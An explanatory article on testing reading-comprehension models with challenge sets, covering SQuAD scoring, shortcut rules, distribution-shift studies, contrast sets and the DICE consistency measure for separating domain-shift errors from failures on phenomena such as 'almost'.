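# Separating domain-shift effects from genuine capability when testing reading-comprehension models on challenge sets

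## What does a wrong answer on a challenge set show?

Reading comprehension, in natural language processing, is the task of answering a question about a given passage. In the extractive form of the task, the answer is a span of words in the passage, and the system only marks where it begins and ends. A challenge set tests one feature of language, called the phenomenon, such as negation or the word "almost". Its makers usually write or generate the items themselves, by a process quite different from the one that produced the system's training data. A system may therefore fail the test because the text is unfamiliar, not because it cannot handle the phenomenon.

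### The task and its scores

The standard corpus for the extractive task is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 question-answer pairs. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", and the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the span "gravity".

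Two scores are in general use, exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's span is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0. Both returned words are correct (precision 1), and they cover two of the reference's four words once "the" is dropped (recall 0.5), so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The reported F1 is the average over all questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the other workers', people reached 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Most of the disagreements were like the monsoon trough example, where one answer includes words that the other leaves out.

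From 2018 the leading systems learned the task in two stages. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained a neural network on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. This is pre-training, and it needs no questions or answers. They then trained the same network further on SQuAD's questions, adjusting all of its internal parameters, which is fine-tuning. The only new parts at this stage are two vectors, S and E, for the start and end of the answer. If Tᵢ is the network's internal representation of word i, the probability that the answer starts at that word is

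P(start at i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

and the same formula with E in place of S gives the end. The system returns the span from i to j with the highest combined score, S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, where j may not come before i. Nothing in this procedure prescribes how to find the answer. Fine-tuning reinforces whatever makes the right start and end more probable on the training examples.

The best BERT ensemble scored 93.2 F1 on the test questions of SQuAD 1.1, above the leaderboard's human figure of 91.2. Those test questions, however, closely resembled the training questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly assigned 80 per cent of the articles to training, 10 per cent to development and 10 per cent to testing. BERT was therefore not fine-tuned on questions about the test articles, although its pre-training on Wikipedia may well have included their text. The test is in-distribution because the training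 and test questions are both about Wikipedia articles and were written by the same pool of workers following the same instructions.

### Right answers without the reading

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, discuss the SQuAD question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" One sentence of the passage reports building activity in palaces and churches, and a later one lists examples with their dates in brackets, including the church (1688-1692). A careful reader finds the answer by connecting the two sentences, but a much cruder rule, picking a date close to the main words of the question, also finds it. Such a rule is a shortcut, because it gives right answers on the dataset without the processing that the dataset's makers wanted to test.

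Weissenborn and colleagues built a deliberately simple network, FastQA, which came close to the best published systems on SQuAD, and then examined a sample of its answers by hand. The rule "right type of answer, near the question's words" covered 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence that FastQA relied on this rule, since a careful reader would also have given the 44 correct answers. When asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, FastQA returned the date of the record high, a mistake a careful reader would not have made.

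In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) examined how much of SQuAD is open to such rules. They shortened the questions and gave them to BiDAF, a strong pre-BERT system. On a passage about the hacking of Sony's e-mails, the word "When" was enough for BiDAF to answer "November 2014", the only date in the passage. Given only the first four words of each question, BiDAF scored 44.6 F1, compared with 77.2 given the whole question. The researchers also found that 76 per cent of SQuAD's answers are in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. It scored 45.2 on the 16 per cent of questions that they classed as hard by these two criteria.

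*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) names three shortcut rules: word matching (taking the answer from the sentence most like the question), type matching (taking the only person, place or date in the passage) and answer position (taking the answer from the first sentence). *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) provides some evidence on why models learn such rules. In its experiments on two synthetic datasets, models learned questions with shortcut solutions earlier than challenging ones, and a high share of shortcut questions in the training data hindered the learning of harder skills later.

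An in-distribution test cannot expose a model's reliance on quirks of its dataset. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, explains why with an example from a related task, deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. Crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction often just insert "not", so a model trained on their sentences learns to answer "contradiction" whenever it encounters a negation. If the data is split at random, the same pattern appears in the training and test sets, and the model gets test answers right by relying on the negation. Linzen adds that comparing the model's scores with human scores is arguably unfair, because the model has been trained extensively on the dataset's quirks and the human annotators have not.

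### Tests from outside the training data

If the problem is that the training and test data come from one source, an obvious remedy is to take the test data from another, as challenge sets (also called test suites) do. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace these sets to the evaluation of machine translation around 1990. They add that challenge sets are useful because a benchmark taken from ordinary text has few examples of rare phenomena, so a model can fail on all of them and still have a good average. They also found that challenge sets for reading comprehension had received much less attention than those for translation and inference. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) still reported a lack of public challenge sets for the task.

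An early landmark, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), added one sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage, worded like the question but irrelevant to the answer. One passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. When the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, the BiDAF model changed its answer from Elway to Dean. Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. These figures use the worst of several candidate sentences for each passage, which exaggerates the effect somewhat. With a single sentence chosen at random, the drop was smaller but still large (BiDAF went from 75.5 to 45.7), while human F1 fell by only 3.4 points. Retraining on such sentences helped, but most of the benefit disappeared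 when the fake answers and the sentence's position changed.

Less adversarial changes to the passages lower scores less. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with versions revised by Wikipedia editors, and the F1 scores of BERT and related models fell by at most about 3 per cent. However, newer large language models also made some of the resulting errors.

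In Jia and Liang's test, the question and nearly all of the passage still come from SQuAD, so it is hard to attribute the failures to an unfamiliar subject. However, the test does not target any particular feature of language. Testing whether a model handles "almost" requires many passages in which the answer depends on that word, and existing corpora contain hardly any, so the passages have to be created.

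### Naomi Daniel's goal

*Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) uses a challenge set of generated reports of imaginary football matches. In one report, Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres, and then Amanda Collins "slotted in from 23 metres". The answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" is Daniel. Inserting "almost" before "curled in" changes the answer to Collins, because Daniel no longer scored. Schlegel and colleagues call this kind of insertion a semantics-altering modification, or SAM. Shortcuts can fail on SAMs because the sentence keeps nearly all of its words. For example, the rule "take the name next to the largest number and the word *goal*" gives Daniel in both versions.

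Suppose a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia questions is given the version with "almost" and still answers "Daniel". It may have correctly identified the two players and compared 26 with 23, and failed only on the phenomenon being tested, because it did not account for the one word that cancels the goal.

Alternatively, the model may never have learned to compare distances in match reports, because its training questions did not require it. It still has to return some span. Of the two sentences, only Daniel's contains the word "goal", and Daniel is also the first person named in the report, so word matching and answer position would both produce the answer "Daniel". The model would give that answer with or without "almost", so the answer is no evidence of how it treats the word. In that case the error comes from domain shift, which is any difference between training and test material other than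 the phenomenon being tested, such as topic, style, question type or answer format.

Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024) state in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* that challenge sets confound errors due to the phenomenon being tested with errors due to the shift in the data. For example, a model trained on trivia questions is more likely to make mistakes on football reports simply because their vocabulary and the way their sentences connect are different. This problem is hard to avoid. Challenge sets are useful because their material comes from a different process than the training data, so it is unlikely to contain the cues a model picked up in training. For the same reason, it is unlikely to resemble anything the model has trained on.

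The capability is best defined as correct processing of the phenomenon wherever it affects the answer, without reference to what goes on inside the model. A model that has this capability for "almost" does not count a goal that Daniel almost curled in, and it does the equivalent for other players, questions and kinds of text. The definition leaves open whether such a model also understands the word.

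Raw accuracy on the challenge set does not measure this capability, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let t be the share of items on which the model can cope with the report and the question, "almost" aside, and let c be the share of those on which it also processes "almost" correctly. Leaving lucky guesses out of account,

accuracy = t × c

Models can score 30 per cent for different reasons. One model may follow every football report but usually ignore "almost" (t = 1, c = 0.3). Another may follow only three reports in ten but always handle "almost" correctly in those (t = 0.3, c = 1). A third may have t = 0.6 and c = 0.5. These models need different remedies, but their accuracy is the same. Separating t from c requires a second measurement on the same items, which Schlegel and colleagues obtain by testing each report in three versions. This would be unnecessary if t were always close to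 1, that is, if models lost little when they moved from one kind of text to another.

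## How far do scores fall when only the kind of text changes?

One way to measure how much a change of text lowers scores is to rebuild a familiar test with passages from another source and keep the rest of the procedure the same. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They built four new test sets and ran more than 100 existing SQuAD models on them. The new questions do not target negation, "almost" or any other phenomenon, so a fall in scores cannot come from one that the test's makers added deliberately.

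### Four new tests made the old way

Miller and colleagues built the first new set to test the procedure, using 48 unused Wikipedia articles from the same list of 10,000 from which SQuAD was drawn. They used versions of the articles from around June 2016, when SQuAD appeared. For the other three sets, they used New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They chose passages that matched SQuAD's in length, then hired crowdworkers to write and answer questions with the original instructions and interface, at the original pay adjusted for inflation. Each set has between about 8,000 and 10,000 questions.

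The models came from the SQuAD leaderboard and ran exactly as submitted. They ranged from BiDAF to the later pre-trained networks BERT and XLNet. On the new Wikipedia questions, they lost an average of 1.5 F1 points, so repeating the procedure lowered scores only slightly. They lost 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Exact match fell further, by 20.0 points on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon.

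The table gives F1 scores from Miller and colleagues for three people and five of the models. Delphi is the only one of the five trained on other question-answering datasets as well as SQuAD.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Delphi | 94.7 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
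| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |

XLNet matched humans on SQuAD but trailed them by more than ten points on Amazon reviews. Models with higher SQuAD scores generally did better on the new test sets, and their scores fell less. On Amazon reviews, BERT-Large dropped 11.9 points and BiDAF dropped 21.0.

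These are large losses for a test with no special difficulty built into it. BiDAF scores 21 points lower on ordinary questions about Amazon reviews than on SQuAD. If it scored 21 points lower on a challenge set on negation written in the style of those reviews, the change in the kind of text could explain the whole drop.

### What the human scores rule out

The Reddit and Amazon questions may have ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers, so that even the most capable reader could not score well on them. To check this, three of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each test themselves, after practising on 500 questions from SQuAD's training set and comparing their answers with the references. Like the models, they had practised only on Wikipedia passages.

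People's average F1 fell by 0.1 points on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. The kind of text probably explains little of even these small losses, because the same people lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions. Compared with scores on the new Wikipedia set, people lost 0.2 points on Reddit and 0.3 on Amazon, while the models lost about 12.5 and 16.

The human scores therefore rule out bad questions as the whole explanation. Miller and colleagues found further evidence for this when they reviewed the Amazon questions on which the crowdworkers had disagreed and removed the faulty questions and wrong answers. The models' average score then fell by 0.09 points.

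The new sets might also contain more of the question types that models already find hard on SQuAD. To test this, the researchers took a model's SQuAD score for each type of answer (a person, a number, an adjective phrase and so on) and averaged those scores in the proportions found in the new set. For Reddit, this predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, against an actual loss of 14.0. Similar calculations predicted a loss of 1.9 points when questions were grouped by how far their grammar differs from that of the sentence with the answer, and almost no loss when they were grouped by the kind of reasoning required. Most of the loss must therefore have come from models doing worse on questions about Reddit posts than on questions of the same type about Wikipedia.

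These results don't show that Amazon reviews are as easy for a model to learn as Wikipedia articles, since the people who took the test had been reading reviews for years. A model trained on thousands of questions about reviews might still score only 82, because reviews are informal and leave much unstated. In that case, the drop would come mostly from the difficulty of the material and not from the change in the kind of text. Miller and colleagues built test sets but no matching training sets, so they could not measure how such a model would do.

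### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue that a fall in scores has no clear meaning without that missing measurement. They call the training material the source and the new material the target, and use three scores:

- SS, the score of a model that trains and is tested on the source
- ST, the score of a model that trains on the source and is tested on the target
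- TT, the score of a model that trains and is tested on the target

Most studies report the source drop, which is SS − ST. Calderon and colleagues add the target drop, TT − ST, which is the loss compared with a model that had the right training data. The two are related by

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

where the term in brackets is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of material, each with its own training data.

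The source drop alone does not show how much of a loss comes from the domain shift. Suppose a model scores 90 on its source and 70 on the target, a source drop of 20. If a model trained on the target scores only 72 there, the target drop is 2. The other 18 points reflect harder material, and better-matched training data would recover almost none of the loss. If the target-trained model instead scores 88, the target drop is 18, and the shift causes nearly all of the loss.

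Calderon and colleagues sort shifts into four scenarios by whether each drop is positive or negative. The table illustrates them with invented scores, starting with the two cases above.

| Scenario | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic (mostly harder material) | 90 | 70 | 72 | 20 | 2 |
| Classic (mostly cost of the shift) | 90 | 70 | 88 | 20 | 18 |
| Observed | 90 | 70 | 65 | 20 | −5 |
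| Unobserved | 70 | 80 | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| No challenge | 80 | 92 | 90 | −12 | −2 |

In the observed scenario, the model's score falls, but it still beats a model trained on the target. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on elementary mathematics problems and then takes a graduate test. It may solve the few easy problems there, while a model trained on graduate problems learned nothing from its training. In the unobserved scenario, the model moves to easier material and its score rises, which hides the fact that training on the target would have raised it further. In the last scenario, the model scores higher on the target than it did on its source, and higher than a model trained on the target. This might happen if it moved from graduate problems to elementary ones.

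The first two rows are both "classic", because both drops are positive, but they call for opposite diagnoses. The scenario's name is therefore not enough for a diagnosis, and the sizes of the drops matter more than their signs.

Calderon and colleagues applied the two measures to more than 14,000 shifts, using 21 models and seven language tasks. For question answering, they divided a later version of SQuAD into six topics, such as history, science and technology, and trained models on each. A large version of RoBERTa averaged 82.0 F1 on its training topic and 81.7 on the others. Its worst source drop was 6.0 points, while its worst target drop was 2.5. Across the fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty between topics accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the source drop. The researchers conclude that challenge-set studies that report only the source drop exaggerate how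 badly models cope with new domains.

That warning is fair for challenge sets, whose makers often choose hard material on purpose, but it doesn't show that the 17.4-point drop on Amazon was mostly due to difficulty. All six of Calderon and colleagues' topics came from Wikipedia, with questions from the same dataset, so the style of passage and question stayed the same when a model went from history to science. Moving from an encyclopedia to product reviews is a much bigger change.

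Delphi's results give some indirect evidence about why SpanBERT's score dropped on Amazon. Delphi was trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, and scored almost the same as SpanBERT on SQuAD. On Amazon it scored 87.7 against SpanBERT's 84.8, and on Reddit 88.0 against 85.4. The two models differ in more than their training data, but the comparison suggests that at least a few points of SpanBERT's drop came from narrow training. Several other models with the same broader training gained little from it.

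Measuring the target drop is harder for a challenge set than for a Wikipedia topic, because someone has to produce thousands of training examples in the style of the challenge set, and many challenge sets are far too small for that. A high score after such training would also be ambiguous, since the model might have learned shortcuts specific to the new examples. And because the target drop is a difference between averages, we can't use it to tell which wrong answers came from the shift.

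### How an unfamiliar text leads to a wrong answer

Unfamiliar vocabulary is the most obvious way for a new kind of text to lower scores. In a football report, "slotted in from 23 metres" describes a goal without using the word, and a model whose training data rarely included the expression may not count it. Miller and colleagues labelled 192 questions from each of their sets by hand. Matching the question's wording to the passage required some world knowledge in 20.3 per cent of the Reddit questions and 18.8 per cent of the Amazon ones, compared with 8.3 per cent in SQuAD. The reweighting by reasoning type showed that this difference alone does not explain the lower scores.

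A model may also understand every word but be unable to do what the question requires. For instance, the question about Naomi Daniel's goal requires comparing two distances, which the model's training questions may never have involved.

Some errors are only about where an answer begins and ends. Schlegel and colleagues found models returning "from 26 metres" where the reference was "26 metres". Their own scoring accepts such answers, but standard scoring gives them partial credit on F1 and none on exact match. Datasets differ in where they set these boundaries because annotators differ in how much detail they include. This may explain why XLNet lost about 10 points of F1 but 40 of exact match on the New York Times. A gap that wide suggests that XLNet often found roughly the right words but marked the wrong boundaries. Miller and colleagues ruled out differences in punctuation characters but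 did not identify the cause.

Passage length matters if a model relies on there being few candidate answers. The rule "take the only date in the passage" fails once a longer passage contains six dates. Length did not cause the drops on Reddit and Amazon, since the researchers had matched it and the small remaining differences in word and sentence counts did not explain them. The order of a passage can matter too. Schlegel and colleagues found that models trained on SearchQA, a dataset whose passages do not consist of coherent sentences, did poorly on their football reports, which describe events in a connected sequence.

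They found the same for models trained on WikiHop, whose questions are not in natural language. A WikiHop query gives an entity and a relation, and the model has to supply the missing item. A model can become good at this without learning how "who", "when" or "which of the two" determines the kind of answer wanted.

### Measurements on newer models

Nearly all the models that Miller and colleagues tested date from 2016 to 2019 and had learned question answering from SQuAD alone, so their scores don't show how much current systems would lose on Reddit or Amazon passages. Calderon and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which learned the task from four worked examples in its instructions. It averaged 71.0 F1 when the examples were on the same topic as the question and 71.1 when they were not. But only the examples changed domain, while the much larger body of text GPT-4 was trained on stayed the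 same. Defining a shift away from that text is a separate problem.

Wikipedia's revision histories offer one way to measure such a shift when a model's training data is public. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) collected edited versions of passages from six question-answering datasets, keeping those that still contained the answer. For each of eight open models, they measured how similar every version was to the text of the same article in the model's training data. Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was right 71.1 per cent of the time on the most similar group of passages and 12.5 per cent on one of the least similar groups. Human accuracy showed no consistent decline.

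A score of 12.5 per cent on yes/no questions is far worse than guessing, which the selection of questions helps explain. Wu and colleagues had first removed every question that the model could answer correctly without the passage, so a model that ignores the passage and repeats its original answer is wrong nearly every time. The low score may therefore mean that the model had largely stopped using the passage. Accuracy fell less than a third as steeply on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, as on SQuAD 2.0. The results show that the problem did not end with BERT, but the models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters and were well behind the leading systems even in 2025, so the results do not show how large the problem is in those systems.

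In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on Miller and colleagues' test sets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, on 2,048 SQuAD questions many times, varying the learning rate and which three layers they trained. For each choice of layers, the scores on SQuAD and on a shifted test lay approximately on a straight line after the researchers rescaled them to spread out values near 0 and 100 per cent. The older models had followed a similar pattern. But when the researchers trained only the later layers, the line was flatter, so a gain on SQuAD brought a smaller gain on the shifted tests.

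How much of a skill carries over to new text depends on how a model was trained as well as on the text. In the older results, XLNet and a variant called XLNet-123 scored within 0.2 points of each other on SQuAD, but on New York Times text one lost 10.7 points and the other 2.2. A tester therefore cannot correct for domain shift by adjusting every model's challenge-set score by the same amount, because the right adjustment differs from model to model.

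## How do paired passages separate the two causes of failure?

If a model answers "Daniel" when the report reads "almost curled in", it may have misread "almost", or it may do badly on football reports in general. A tester can separate these explanations by comparing passages that differ in only a few words. Linguists have long used this method with minimal pairs, words such as "pat" and "bat" that differ in only one sound, so the change in meaning must come from that sound. An unfamiliar topic or question format should affect a model's answers to both passages of a pair, so if the model fails on only one, the likely cause is the words that differ.

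### Contrast sets

The simplest way to keep the domain constant is to edit items from the dataset the model trained on. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Researchers who knew each dataset well, in most cases its creators, took items from its test set and made small edits that usually changed the correct answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. For example, one passage in the dataset ROPES describes gibberellins as hormones that cause a plant to grow. The editors changed this to "stop growing", which reverses what a reader should conclude about a plant with more of these hormones.

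The edited version keeps the topic, style and question format of the training data, so domain shift can explain little of a failure on it. The editors also did not look at a model's answers, because doing so might have led them to target that model's particular weaknesses.

Gardner and colleagues score contrast sets by consistency, the share of sets in which the model answers every version correctly. If each set has two versions with different answers, a model that ignores the edited words gives the same answer to both. It gets at most one right, so its consistency is zero even though its accuracy can reach 50 per cent.

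The table gives results for four reading-comprehension datasets. DROP requires counting, sorting and arithmetic, Quoref requires working out whom a pronoun refers to, and ROPES requires applying a general statement to a new situation. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google. Each model was among the best of its time and had been trained on the corresponding dataset.

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Consistency | Edited versions per set |
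|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| Quoref (F1) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| ROPES (exact match) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 4.8 |

In the consistency scores for DROP, Quoref and ROPES, an answer counted as correct if its F1 was above 0.8. Consistency scores are not comparable between datasets because a model has to answer nearly six versions correctly in an average BoolQ set but only two in a ROPES set.

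The edited items might be harder than the originals. To check this, the researchers themselves answered at least 100 original items and one edited version of each, for four of the ten datasets. Nobody answered items that they had edited. On ROPES, people scored 3.0 points lower on the edited items and the model scored 15.2 lower, so added difficulty explains little of the model's loss. On Quoref, people scored 6.8 points lower and the model 15.1, so added difficulty may explain almost half of the model's loss.

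The researchers did not run this check on DROP, where some edits deliberately add a reasoning step to the question. But those edits were not the main cause of the model's low score. In a sample of 100 edited items, the model scored 67.5 F1 on questions with an added step, 53.2 on edits that reversed part of the question's meaning (such as changing "shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events.

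Contrast sets can also target a single phenomenon. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) contains 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that include a negation and about edited versions of those passages. Crowdworkers edited each passage in three ways: they paraphrased the negated statement, changed which part of it the negation applied to, and removed the negation. The best model, which had trained on questions from the same collection, reached 73.3 per cent accuracy. Its consistency, meaning how often it answered a question correctly for all four versions of the passage, was only 42.2 per cent, compared with 81.6 per cent for people. Always giving the most common answer would score 47.8 per cent on accuracy and 1.4 per cent on consistency, so consistency is much harder to reach by guessing. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) still uses consistency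 alongside accuracy.

### A new set for every corpus

A contrast set avoids domain shift only for models trained on the dataset it came from. A DROP contrast set is a fair test for a model trained on DROP, but it introduces domain shift for a model trained on SQuAD. To find out which of the two datasets teaches models more about "almost", a tester would need a contrast set for each. The comparison would still be difficult because the two models would have answered different items.

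Experts also have to construct and check the edits for each set, which took about 16 hours each for DROP and BoolQ, 35 for Quoref and 65 for ROPES. This is far less work than building a dataset, but someone has to repeat it for every new dataset, after deciding which phenomena that dataset is meant to test.

Programs can do part of this work. *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021) describes a method that alters the reasoning steps a question requires. One model scored 82.2 F1 on the original questions, 49.9 on the generated ones, and 58.1 on a subset of the generated questions that people had checked. The checked subset's score was higher partly because some generated items were faulty and partly because the subset had a different mix of edits. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 3,000 edited items for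 deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. People checked 10 per cent of them. Both methods still take their items from existing datasets, so the problem for models trained elsewhere remains.

### Three versions of one report

Schlegel and colleagues wanted one test for models trained on any extractive dataset. Its football reports are unfamiliar to all of these models, so the researchers check, for each item, whether the unfamiliarity alone makes a model fail. Each item has one question and three versions of a report. The table shows the versions for "Who scored the farthest goal?", cut to the two relevant sentences.

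| Version | Daniel's sentence | Collins's sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Naomi Daniel curled in a goal from 26 metres | Amanda Collins slotted in from 23 metres | Daniel |
| Intervention | Naomi Daniel almost curled in a goal from 26 metres | the same | Collins |
| Control | none | the same | Collins |

A correct answer on the baseline is evidence that the model can find the right player in a football report when given this question. It counts against several domain-shift explanations, such as that the model fails to treat "curled in a goal" as scoring or a "who" question as needing a name.

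A correct answer on the control makes similar explanations for a failure on the other sentence less likely. In the full report, that sentence also refers to Collins as "she" and names another player, Linda Burger, whose weak clearance came just before the goal. The model has to understand "slotted in" as scoring, connect "she" to Collins, and avoid answering "Burger".

A correct answer on the intervention shows that the model did not just repeat "Daniel". But on its own, it is weak evidence that the model processed "almost", because a model that always picks the last scorer would also answer "Collins". If the model also gets the baseline right, it must have changed its answer when "almost" appeared.

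Suppose a model gets the baseline and the control right but the intervention wrong. It found Daniel in the baseline, where her goal counted, and Collins in the control, where Daniel's sentence was missing. The intervention adds one word to the same two sentences. Schlegel and colleagues therefore attribute this error to the modification rather than to domain shift.

The baseline alone would not justify that conclusion, because its answer is in a different sentence from the intervention's. A model might process "almost" correctly and reject Daniel, but never have encountered "slotted in" and so fail to identify the second goal. It still has to return a span, and it picks Burger. This model gets the baseline right and the intervention wrong, so a tester who compared only those two versions would conclude that it cannot handle "almost". But the model would probably also fail the control, which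 doesn't contain "almost". The tester could then attribute the error to the unfamiliar text and set the item aside.

The control is not enough on its own either. A model that doesn't understand Daniel's sentence may answer "Collins" on both the control and the intervention without processing "almost". Only its wrong answer on the baseline shows that it didn't understand the sentence.

The method works only if the correct answers to all three versions are certain. Schlegel and colleagues therefore use a program that writes the reports from scratch, because if it inserted modifications into existing passages, someone would have to check by hand how each one changed the meaning. The program starts with a list of events that meets the question's requirements. For the farthest goal, the list must include at least two goals, and the goal marked for modification must have the greater distance. The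 program then turns the events into sentences using 25 templates and a grammar of 230 rules. According to Schlegel's doctoral thesis, *Emerging Evaluation Paradigms in Natural Language Understanding* (2021), the templates and grammar came from newspaper match reports and Wikipedia articles on World Cup finals.

All three versions use the same events and wording, so the correct answers follow from the list. Besides "almost", the inserted expressions include "couldn't", "was prevented from" and "lacked the nerve to". A report can contain up to three of them, and the control omits every sentence that has one.

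### From three answers to one score

Schlegel and colleagues call their measure Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation, or DICE. Let B⁺ be the set of items on which the model answers the baseline correctly, and let I⁺ and C⁺ be the corresponding sets for the intervention and the control. Then

DICE = |B⁺ ∩ I⁺ ∩ C⁺| / |B⁺ ∩ C⁺|

where ∩ selects the items that belong to all the sets it joins, and the vertical bars give their number. The denominator is the number of items with a correct baseline and control. The numerator is the number of those on which the model also got the intervention right. If a model fails an item's baseline or control, that item doesn't affect the score at all. Consistency would treat it as a failure, because its denominator is the total number of items.

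In the earlier formula, accuracy = t × c, t represents coping with the report and c represents processing the modification. The share of items with both the baseline and the control answered correctly estimates t, and DICE estimates c.

The formula also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Under ordinary exact match, answering "from 26 metres" instead of "26 metres" would make a model fail baselines and controls that it had understood. Schlegel and colleagues therefore use a relaxed rule. If A is the expected answer and Â is the model's answer, then

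rEMₖ(Â, A) = 1 if Â has at most k words and contains A, and 0 otherwise

In the tests, k was 5. "From 26 metres" has three words and contains "26 metres", so it counts as correct. The limit stops a model from getting credit for returning a whole sentence that includes the answer. The rule is lenient only about extra words, so "Collins" is still wrong when the expected answer is "Amanda Collins".

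### Two models with the same raw score

Two hypothetical models show how DICE differs from the simpler scores. Both take a test of 1,000 items, each with three versions, and both answer 150 interventions correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention correct | 150 | 150 |
| Baseline and control correct | 400 | 160 |
| All three correct | 80 | 80 |
| Accuracy on the interventions | 15% | 15% |
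| Consistency over all three versions | 8% | 8% |
| DICE | 80/400 = 20% | 80/160 = 50% |

Model A handles the football reports far more often than Model B, but when it does, it handles the modification only one time in five. Model B fails the baseline or the control on 840 of the 1,000 items. It handles the modification on half of the 160 items where it passes both. The two models have the same accuracy on the interventions because A's advantage with the reports offsets B's advantage with the modifications. Consistency doesn't distinguish them either, since it also counts failures caused by unfamiliar text.

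Knowing why a model fails helps in choosing its further training. More practice with football reports might help Model B considerably. Model A already gets 400 of the reports right and mostly goes wrong when a modification appears, so it has more to gain from examples in which words like "almost" change the answer.

Each model also has 70 correct intervention answers that DICE leaves out because the model got the baseline or control for those items wrong. Some of these answers may reflect real processing of the modification, but others will be accidents, as when a model returns "Collins" for all three versions. Whether the remaining items represent the model fairly is a separate statistical problem.

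Discarding items makes the score less stable. For Model B, 16 more or fewer correct interventions among the 160 would move DICE by 10 points, while for Model A the same number would move it by 4. Schlegel measured this effect by generating the challenge set five times and testing a SQuAD-trained BERT model on each version. The model's accuracy on the baselines averaged 19 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Its DICE score averaged 16 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

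### Scoring without the control

In their 2024 paper, Schlegel and colleagues define DICE without the control:

DICE = |B⁺ ∩ I⁺| / |B⁺|

They present this as part of a summary of the earlier method and don't discuss the omission. The omission can change the results considerably. Suppose Model A gets the baseline right on 500 items, including the 400 where it also gets the control right. On the other 100 it fails even the control, so it will rarely find the same answer in the intervention. If it does so 5 times, its score is 17 per cent (85/500), close to the original 20 per cent (80/400).

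Model B might get 400 baselines right, including the 160 with a correct control. If it gets the intervention right on 12 of the other 240 items, its score is 92/400, or 23 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the original formula. Most of the added failures come from items on which the model couldn't find the second scorer even with Daniel's sentence removed. The shorter formula's score therefore includes some effects of domain shift, and scores from the two formulas are not interchangeable.

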